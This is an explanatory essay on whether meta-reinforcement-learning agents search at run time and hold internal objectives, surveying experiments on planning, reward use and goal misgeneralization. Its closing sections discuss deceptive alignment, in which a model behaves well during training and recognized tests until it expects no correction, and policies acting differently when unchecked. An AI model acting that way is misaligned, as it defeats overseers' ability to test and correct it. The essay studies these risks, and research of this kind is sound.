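A Sokoban player sees every wall, box and target, and each move has a predictable result, so the DRC plans without uncertainty about which task it is in. A Bayes-optimal agent in a hidden task may need a plan that depends on what it finds out, such as reading a note and then opening the door it names. One set of arrows on a board can't express a plan like that. The Sokoban studies therefore support Conjecture's expectation that model-free training can produce planning, but they don't show whether an RL² agent plans over its beliefs.

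### Planning in a place the agent has just learned

In *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments*, Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues (2020) directly tested planning in meta-RL agents. Their simplest game uses a 4 × 4 grid of symbols that changes with every 100-step episode. The agent sees only the symbol on its own square and the symbol it has to reach. Each time it collects the goal, it gets a reward of 1 and a new goal on the same grid. A good agent explores at first and then takes the shortest path to each new goal, even if it has never followed that whole path before.

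Earlier meta-RL agents learned to explore but not to plan. They did about as well as a strategy that explores efficiently to find each goal and then forgets the grid. Some of these agents had a memory that stored every step of the episode, so Ritter and colleagues conclude that they failed because they couldn't plan with what they had stored. This is the gap the reviewer had in mind between having a statistic and using it to make a decision.

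The team then designed the Episodic Planning Network, which applies the same attention operation several times to its memories and the current goal, and uses the agent's current position only at the end. After a few goals in a new grid, this agent took the shortest paths. In a harder game built from Google Street View images, it reached 28.7 goals per episode in a part of Paris it had never visited. Earlier agents with a similar memory reached at most 14.5, and an LSTM reached 10.0.

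The trained network seems to do something like value iteration, a standard planning algorithm that spreads information outward from the goal. For shortest paths, the rule is

distance(s) = 1 + the smallest distance(s′) among the neighbors s′ of s,

with a distance of 0 at the goal itself. The first round finds the places one step from the goal, the second round finds those two steps away, and so on. Ritter and colleagues trained decoders to read the distance to the goal from the network's state after each repetition of the attention operation. The more repetitions there were, the longer the distances they could read. This held for up to six repetitions, although the agent had trained with four. Agents that used four repetitions also played better than agents that used two, especially on maps larger than those in training.

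This is good evidence of run-time search in a meta-RL agent with frozen weights, but the design contributed to the result. The researchers chose a repeated operation and withheld the current position from it because they thought the network might then learn a map of distances. The network still had to learn the computation in training, so the agent falls between the DRC and an agent like TreeQN, whose designers built in the tree search. *Graph schemas as abstractions for transfer learning, inference, and planning* (2023) notes that agents of this kind match optimal planning only after billions of training steps.

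The analysis also covers planning only on a map the agent already knows, because the researchers filled its memory with every connection before decoding the distances. While it is still exploring, the agent may be following a stored rule. In the grid game, it performed about as well as a hand-coded agent that avoided visited squares while exploring and then planned optimally. Ritter and colleagues leave planning over beliefs to future work.

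Success on a wider range of tasks would not show whether an agent searches when it acts. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which Jakob Bauer and colleagues described in 2023, adapts to new tasks about as quickly as people do, but a good stored policy could do that without searching.

An agent may also do part of the work between decisions. Fang (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a transformer on a range of planning tasks inspired by experiments on rodents. The network learned to cache intermediate computations in its memory as it went along and read them when it had to decide, a strategy that didn't fit standard model-free learning or standard planning. In a new maze, for example, an agent could work out which way leads home from each place it remembers, then look up the direction when it reaches a junction. Training would not have stored that direction, because the maze is new, but the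 agent would not be comparing routes at the junction either.

### Telling a stored answer from a searched one

The simplest test is to give the agent more time to compute before it acts, which may improve the result of a search but not of a lookup. But a network can benefit from extra time for other reasons. Information in the DRC spreads mostly one square per pass, so even a fixed rule would work better after a few more passes if it depended on distant squares. The test is more convincing when the benefit grows with the depth of the problem, as it did in Sokoban, where extra time helped more on levels with longer solutions. A lack of improvement is weaker evidence against search, because a short search could finish within a single pass.

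Applying this test to a bandit agent would take some care, because repeating an observation gives the agent new evidence. If it receives "left arm, reward 1" twice, it counts the second copy as another win and changes its belief. In Sokoban, the experimenter can show the same board again without telling the agent anything new. For a bandit agent, the experimenter would have to include blank steps in training and then check whether adding more of them improves the agent's closest decisions.

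Editing the comparison between options is more revealing than editing the plan, because an agent with a stored route would also respond to edits of its plan. The 2025 Sokoban study edited the comparison by cutting the connections between competing directions. The same could work for the planner in the bandit game with three pulls left, which preferred the unknown arm by 1.76 to 1.74. The 1.76 depends partly on a value of 1.36 for the two pulls that would follow a win. If an experimenter found this value in the network and lowered it to 1.30, the total would fall to 1.73 and the planner would choose the known arm. A player that works from a table of thresholds has no such value to change.

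A third approach is to change the environment so that a stored answer no longer works. Bush and colleagues made walls appear and disappear during a level, and the DRC changed its plan to a new route. This is some evidence of search, but training had included hundreds of thousands of layouts, so a stored function from layouts to routes might also have adjusted. A more drastic change, such as making boxes slide two squares at a time, would make the stored function fail. The DRC would probably fail too, because although it would still be searching, the model in its weights assumes that a push moves a box by one square.

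Altered dynamics are therefore most useful as a test when the agent can learn about the change during the episode. Suppose an agent has learned a map and then finds one road closed. The experimenter moves the agent to a distant place from which the best route used to include that road. A planner would take the detour immediately. An agent that had cached a direction for each place would head for the closed road, unless it had updated all its directions when it found the closure. This test could separate planning at the moment of choice from the kind of caching that Fang describes.

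### Agents that write out their plans

Language models can write candidate plans as text and read them back, so part of any search may be visible. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes two ways of using RL to help language models plan. RL can train a function that guides a separate search algorithm, such as a tree search, or it can train the model itself to plan better. Only planning done by the model itself could make it a mesa-optimizer.

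*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) applies the RL² approach to language models with a method called LaMer. The agent gets up to three attempts at a task, each from the same starting position. After a failed attempt, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next try. The agent's weights remain fixed while this text stays in its context, so the text serves the same function as the hidden state in RL².

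Training gives each attempt credit for later ones. If g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the rewards from the three attempts, the return that training assigns to the start of the first is

G = g₁ + 0.6 × g₂ + 0.36 × g₃,

leaving aside the discount within each attempt. Success is worth 10, so a failed first attempt still earns 6 if the second succeeds. Training also rewards the written reflection according to how well the next attempt goes.

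Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and compared the result with the same model trained on single attempts by GiGPO, the strongest of the standard RL methods they tried. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent solved within one, two and three attempts.

| Task | Training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
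| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Minesweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Web shopping | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Web shopping | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

In Minesweeper and web shopping, the LaMer agent does worse on the first attempt and much better by the third, as we would expect if it gives up some immediate success for information. The large gain in Minesweeper doesn't require better planning, though. Each attempt starts from the same position, so a square that hid a mine the first time should hide one again, and the agent only has to remember it. In Sokoban, the agent can see the whole board from the start, so a gain there must come from making better use of what it sees. These Sokoban levels have two boxes on a 6 × 6 board and are much easier than the DRC's.

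Written reflections were important for the improvement in Sokoban. Agents that kept only a record of their earlier moves solved 34.8% of levels within three attempts, while agents that kept only their reflections solved 56.4%. In Minesweeper the figures were 69.5% and 80.5%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reflections work better because they are shorter and more focused.

Across its three attempts, a LaMer agent does something close to what Demski calls selection. It tries a plan, sees how it turns out and tries another from the same starting point. But it tests these plans by carrying them out in the environment, whereas a planner would predict their results before acting. The model may also compare options within an attempt, since its prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning before each move, but the success rates don't show whether it does.

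*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) uses a similar sequence of attempts and reflections, but "search" in its title means searching for information, which doesn't imply that the agents compare plans.

Text makes it much easier to test whether a plan guides behavior. An experimenter could replace the plan in a reflection with an equally good one and see which the agent follows. If it follows the replacement, the written plan is guiding its moves. If it keeps to its original route, it must be working out its moves from the board, and the experimenter would have to examine the network's activations to learn how.

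## Whether the agent represents an objective of its own

An agent that searches when it acts is a mesa-optimizer only if it ranks its options by an objective represented inside it. For an RL² agent, the obvious candidate for that objective is reward, which the training algorithm maximizes and the network also receives as an input. But the network can use that input as evidence about which task it is in without ranking anything by reward, just as a Pong agent uses the ball's position without preferring one position to another.

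A quantity in the network counts as a mesa-objective only if the network scores candidate actions or plans by it, so that changing the quantity can change which one it chooses. The estimates of future reward that many RL networks produce don't automatically qualify, because often only the training algorithm uses them, not the policy when it chooses actions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) sets a looser standard than the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer. Its "internally-represented goals" include both learned reward models and implicit representations that play a similar role, so a policy that never searches can have a goal in this sense.

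### Three agents and three tests

Suppose a game has two levers, one of which pays more often than the other. In every training episode, a lamp lights up above the better lever. Each win drops a coin into a tray that the agent can see and also sends the agent a reward of 1. Three quite different agents could do well at this game:

- The signal agent keeps a tally of the rewards from each lever and comes to prefer the one with the better record.
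- The cue agent pulls the lever under the lamp.
- The planning agent uses the coins it has seen so far to predict how many more each sequence of pulls would bring, and follows the sequence with the highest total.

After training, an experimenter freezes the weights and changes either the reward input or the lamp, but not the payouts.

| Change | Signal agent | Cue agent | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
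| No reward input | Can't tell the levers apart | Pulls the better lever | Finds the better lever |
| Inverted reward input | Settles on the worse lever | Pulls the better lever | Finds the better lever |
| Lamp above the worse lever | Finds the better lever | Pulls the worse lever | Finds the better lever |

These tests show what information an agent relies on, but not whether it represents an objective. An agent with a stored rule for counting coins would pass all three tests, as the planner does. A planner whose goal was to pull whichever lever was lit would behave like the cue agent. The inversion test doesn't show that the signal agent seeks reward, either. In training, a reward of 1 always accompanied a coin, so an agent that sought coins but couldn't see the tray would make the same mistake.

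Researchers have run versions of these tests. The performance of Wang and colleagues' bandit agents dropped to chance without the reward input, and in a later experiment the agents' choices shifted when the experimenters altered the prediction error that the network received. These agents have to resemble the signal agent, because reward is the only evidence a bandit offers about which arm is better. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 result in which agents improved on new bandits whose best arms were the opposite of those in pretraining, which they could not have done if they had only memorized which arms were good.

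An agent may need the reward less when it has other evidence. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its agent, MetaSTAR, with a version that doesn't receive the previous reward. That version adapted noticeably less well, even on a simulated running task where most rewards are zero, because the timing of the rare rewards still carries information about the task. According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), many methods for settings with no reward after training leave reward out of the inner loop, so the agent adapts from its other observations. If such an agent has an objective, training must have stored it in the weights.

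### A language model that copies more than it learns from reward

The most thorough test of an inverted signal used language models. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave models a record of earlier attempts at a task, each with its reward, and had them try again with their weights fixed. The tasks were two sets of programming problems and a text-based science game. With true rewards, the model Qwen-3.5-9B did better than with no record. It did about as well when the rewards were random or left out, and only slightly worse when they were inverted so that the worst attempts looked best.

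In a second experiment, the team gave six models a fixed set of earlier attempts, for a total of 360 pairs of model and problem. True rewards did better than random rewards, inverted rewards and having no record of attempts in only 14 pairs. This count may understate the effect of reward, because a problem on which the three kinds of reward tie can't reveal an effect. Such ties must be common. True rewards did better than having no record in 147 pairs, and if the rewards made no difference and there were no ties, true rewards would also beat the other two kinds in at least a third of those pairs, or 49, by chance.

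The measurements of copying are more informative, though the team made them only on Qwen-3.5-9B. The table shows the percentage of the model's new programs that matched the best or the worst earlier attempt.

| What the model saw | Best attempt | Worst attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier attempts | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Attempts without rewards | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Attempts with true rewards | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| That attempt's reward inverted | 1.6 | 3.0 |

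Showing the rewards made the model copy the best attempt more often and the worst attempt less often. For the best attempt, adding the true reward had a larger effect than showing the attempt alone. But even with the low reward shown, the model copied the worst attempt more than three times as often as it produced the same program without seeing any attempts. Moving the best attempt to the end of the record raised its copying rate to 13.2%, a far larger change than any reward produced.

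Qwen-3.5-9B looks more like the cue agent than the signal agent, because the presence and position of an example affect what it writes more than the example's reward does. Kwon and colleagues did not test models trained specifically to learn from reward in context, so the finding doesn't apply to RL². But it shows that a system can improve from a record of rewarded attempts while making little use of the rewards.

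### An agent that follows a bad guide

In a more striking case, a meta-trained agent's reward is set against a cue. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent agent to visit colored spheres in a 3D world (*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, 2022). The correct order is hidden and changes each episode. The agent gets a reward of 1 for entering the right sphere and −1 for entering a wrong one. With five spheres, a randomly chosen order has a 1 in 12 chance of being right. During part of the episode, the agent can see a scripted guide that knows the order. The trained agent follows the guide, remembers the route and repeats it after the guide has gone.

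In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) then paired this agent with a guide that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent kept following the guide and received repeated penalties, scoring far worse than an agent that moved at random. The trained agent could observe those penalties because its inputs included its reward, as in RL².

One explanation is that the agent pursues the intended goal under a wrong prior. It met only near-perfect guides in training, so it believes the guide's route is the best available. Another is that its beliefs are correct but its goal is different, so it may recognize that the route is bad and follow the guide anyway. Both agents would make the same choices here.

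A calculation shows how extreme the prior would have to be. Suppose the agent starts with odds of one in a million that a guide is bad. Suppose also that a good guide leads it into a wrong sphere one time in 20, by accident, while a bad guide does so every time. Each penalty then multiplies the odds that the guide is bad by 20. After five penalties the odds are

10⁻⁶ × 20⁵ = 3.2,

so a Bayesian agent would already think the guide was probably bad. If the agent goes on following through many more penalties, its prior for bad guides must be zero or absurdly small. Training that includes only good guides could produce such a prior. But it is also possible that the network has no settled belief about bad guides at all, since the theory that makes trained agents Bayesian covers only histories that are reasonably probable in training.

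Two episodes in the original paper count against both explanations. In one, the guide showed the correct route for 900 steps and then switched to an incorrect one, and the agent switched too. By then the agent had earned rewards on the correct route, and in training the order never changed within an episode, so an agent seeking reward had good reason to stay on the first route. In the other, the guide showed an incorrect route and then disappeared. The agent continued on that route alone, so staying close to the guide can't be its whole goal. "Repeat the latest demonstration" fits both episodes, but a stored rule could produce that behavior without representing a goal.

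The agent may not have known what else to do, because it couldn't solve the task without a guide. In a small, flat world with four spheres, a different agent eventually learned to find the order by trial and error. The main agent's training made the worlds harder as the agent improved, which kept it dependent on the guide. According to Shah and colleagues, goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent has the capabilities it needs for the intended goal but behaves in a way that fits a different goal. They count a capability as present if a little further training would bring it out. If this agent would need a lot of training to learn from its penalties, its failure is partly a lack of capability.

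Their definition doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally, and they treat mesa-optimization as a special case. Observations of the network's internal states also don't establish whether the agent represents a goal. Bhoopchand and colleagues found a "goal neuron" that becomes active whenever the agent is inside a sphere, whether the sphere brings a reward or a penalty, but other parts of the network could still distinguish rewards from penalties.

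Researchers could make progress by reading the network's own estimate of future reward while the agent follows a bad guide. If the estimate stays high, the agent is overestimating the route's reward, as the first explanation requires. If the estimate falls and the agent keeps following, the network contains the information that the route is bad, but the agent's actions don't depend on that information.

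### When the cue and the goal come apart

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent runs through a level to a coin that is normally at the far right. Shah and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that moved the coin elsewhere, and the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. An agent that wanted the coin but expected to find it on the right might also run to the end, though it should stop if it saw the coin on the way. They then made the coin invisible, and the agent's average reward hardly changed, which suggests that it had hit the coin only by accident. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) examined a CoinRun agent's internal state and found signs that it didn't represent the coin at all. If so, the agent neither wants the coin nor has a mistaken belief about where it is.

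More varied training fixed the problem. When the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, the trained agent went to the coin wherever it was, including in places where it had never appeared. Bhoopchand and colleagues propose a similar remedy for the bad-guide problem, training with guides of varying quality. This makes sense under either explanation, because it would correct a wrong prior and also penalize a goal of following the guide.

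But a few informative tasks may not be enough if training only maximizes the average return. If one training episode in 10,000 has a bad guide, and following it loses the agent 10 points, the habit lowers the average return by just 0.001. Regret is the gap between an agent's return on a task and the best return possible there. A method that minimizes the worst expected regret would count the full 10 points, however rare the task. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes expected value, but not when it approximately minimizes the worst regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, although they didn't always find the minimax-regret policy.

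Agents can also behave consistently outside training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and color in a maze, and retrained most of them on a second object. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, including shapes and a color it had never seen. For each agent, they fitted a single score per object to some of the agent's choices. In 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Retrained agents also kept some of their preference for the first object's features.

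Brown and Young computed the table of scores from the agents' choices, so it doesn't show that the agents represent an objective. If a network simply steered more strongly toward crosses than toward rings, its choices would yield consistent scores even though it contained no scores and compared no plans. In the terms of the 2019 paper, Brown and Young measured a behavioral objective, which even things that don't optimize, such as bottle caps, have.

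### Why more behavior may not settle it

Economists and computer scientists face this difficulty when they try to infer what someone wants from what they do. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that further experiments can resolve only part of it. Watching an agent in new environments can rule out many reward functions, but never the one that values every outcome equally, because any behavior is optimal under that function.

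That result assumes that the agent acts optimally. Without that assumption, far more objectives fit the same behavior. An agent that always maximizes coins makes the same choices as an agent that counts each coin as a loss and always does the worst thing by its own standard. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that choosing the simplest explanation of the behavior isn't enough to identify the objective. An observer also needs assumptions about how the agent turns its objective into choices. With a trained network, researchers can at least look for that procedure in the weights.

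### Preferences that training builds into a policy

In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) used meta-training to produce agents with different attitudes to uncertainty. A Bayes-optimal agent is neutral about risk because it maximizes only the average return. It is also neutral about ambiguity because it treats unknown probabilities as if its prior gave the right ones. Grau-Moya and colleagues changed these attitudes by changing how the environment generates experience during training. For example, if another agent anticipates the learner's plans and helps them succeed, the learner becomes risk-seeking and stays risk-seeking after the helper is gone.

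A small example of the opposite case shows how this works. A box pays +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its average is 0 and its variance is 1. Suppose that in training, an adversary forces a loss in half of the draws from the box. The agent then wins only a quarter of the time, so the box is worth

0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.5.

An agent trained to maximize its average reward will learn to give up as much as 0.5 to avoid the box. If its weights are then frozen, it will still do so when the adversary is gone and the draws are fair.

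An observer who knows that the draws are fair could call this agent risk-averse. Grau-Moya and colleagues illustrate risk sensitivity with the formula

value = average + β × variance,

and with β = −0.5, the value of the fair box is also −0.5. So the agent either has the wrong beliefs and no dislike of risk, or the right beliefs and a dislike of risk. This is the same ambiguity as in the bad-guide case, with numbers attached.

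Raising the stakes can distinguish these two descriptions. If the box pays +2 or −2, the pessimist values it at −1, while the risk-averse agent values it at −2 because the variance has risen to 4. But an observer could still describe the agent as a pessimist by supposing that it gets more pessimistic as the stakes rise.

Swapping the payoffs is a better test in some cases. Suppose a box holds red and green marbles in unknown proportions, and the agent avoids it when red pays. If the agent does so because it expects few red marbles, it should choose the box when green pays instead. If it avoids the box both times, no single prior can explain the pattern, and the agent must be averse to ambiguity itself. Grau-Moya and colleagues gave the learner an ensemble of predictors to make it sensitive to ambiguity. The predictors disagree in unfamiliar situations, and the learner learns from experience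 how to respond to the disagreement.

An agent can thus have a stable attitude to risk that its designer never specified and that no variable in the network represents. Training can build a preference into the policy, which determines how the agent responds to each history. The preference alone does not show whether the network also uses it as an objective to compare plans.

### Whether amortized agents are safer

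Millidge argues that amortized agents are probably safer than direct optimizers. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can find a plan that looks nothing like its past behavior. An amortized agent generalizes from behavior that training rewarded, and its abilities in unfamiliar situations are limited by how well the network generalizes, so it is more likely to stay close to its past behavior and less likely to become much more capable suddenly. If unsafe behavior is rare in the solutions it learned from, more computation should make it safer by helping it match them more closely. The main remaining danger is that it generalizes badly.

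The bad-guide agent is a good test of this argument. It stayed very close to its past behavior by following the guide, which was right in every training episode but wrong in the new situation, where doing nothing would have scored higher. So staying near past behavior is safe only to the extent that new situations resemble old ones. Millidge's point about limited abilities holds up better, since this agent did nothing more inventive than follow a route.

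A reader of Millidge's essay objected that describing a system as a model of a distribution doesn't make it benign, because almost anything can be described that way. Better data doesn't solve the problem either, since nobody has a dataset of how a very capable system should act in situations that have never arisen. The same reader expected developers to build systems that search more, because search is useful. Conjecture expects planning to emerge as RL² agents get larger, and ordinary RL has already produced it in the Sokoban network. Millidge also allows that an amortized function might contain a direct optimizer, in which case the safety argument no longer applies.

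Some risks don't depend on whether the agent is a mesa-optimizer. An agent can competently do the wrong thing in a new situation without searching or representing an objective, and preferences from early training can survive later training in an ordinary maze-running network. Continued training offers limited protection because, as Evan Hubinger pointed out on the AI safety podcast AXRP, a model has to respond to each new situation before training can correct its response. If one response could do irreversible harm, avoiding that harm depends on how the model generalizes, whatever mechanism produces the response.

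Other risks do depend on run-time search. An agent that compares plans can arrive at a harmful one that training never rewarded, and more time to think may make it better at finding such plans. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a related danger for agents that plan with learned models of the world and of reward. If the reward model is biased, a more accurate world model lets the agent pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

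Deceptive alignment, as Hubinger calls it, is the risk that depends most on whether an agent counts as a mesa-optimizer. A model with the wrong objective works out that it is in training and that acting on its objective would lead training to change it, so it behaves well until it expects no correction. Besides being a mesa-optimizer, such a model needs an understanding of its own training and an objective that extends beyond the current episode. A bandit agent with a few counts in memory has neither. A policy that doesn't search might also behave differently when nobody is checking, if training happened to reward that, but it wouldn't devise the strategy. Testers can catch the bad-guide agent by giving it a bad guide, but a deceptive model that recognized the test would pass it.
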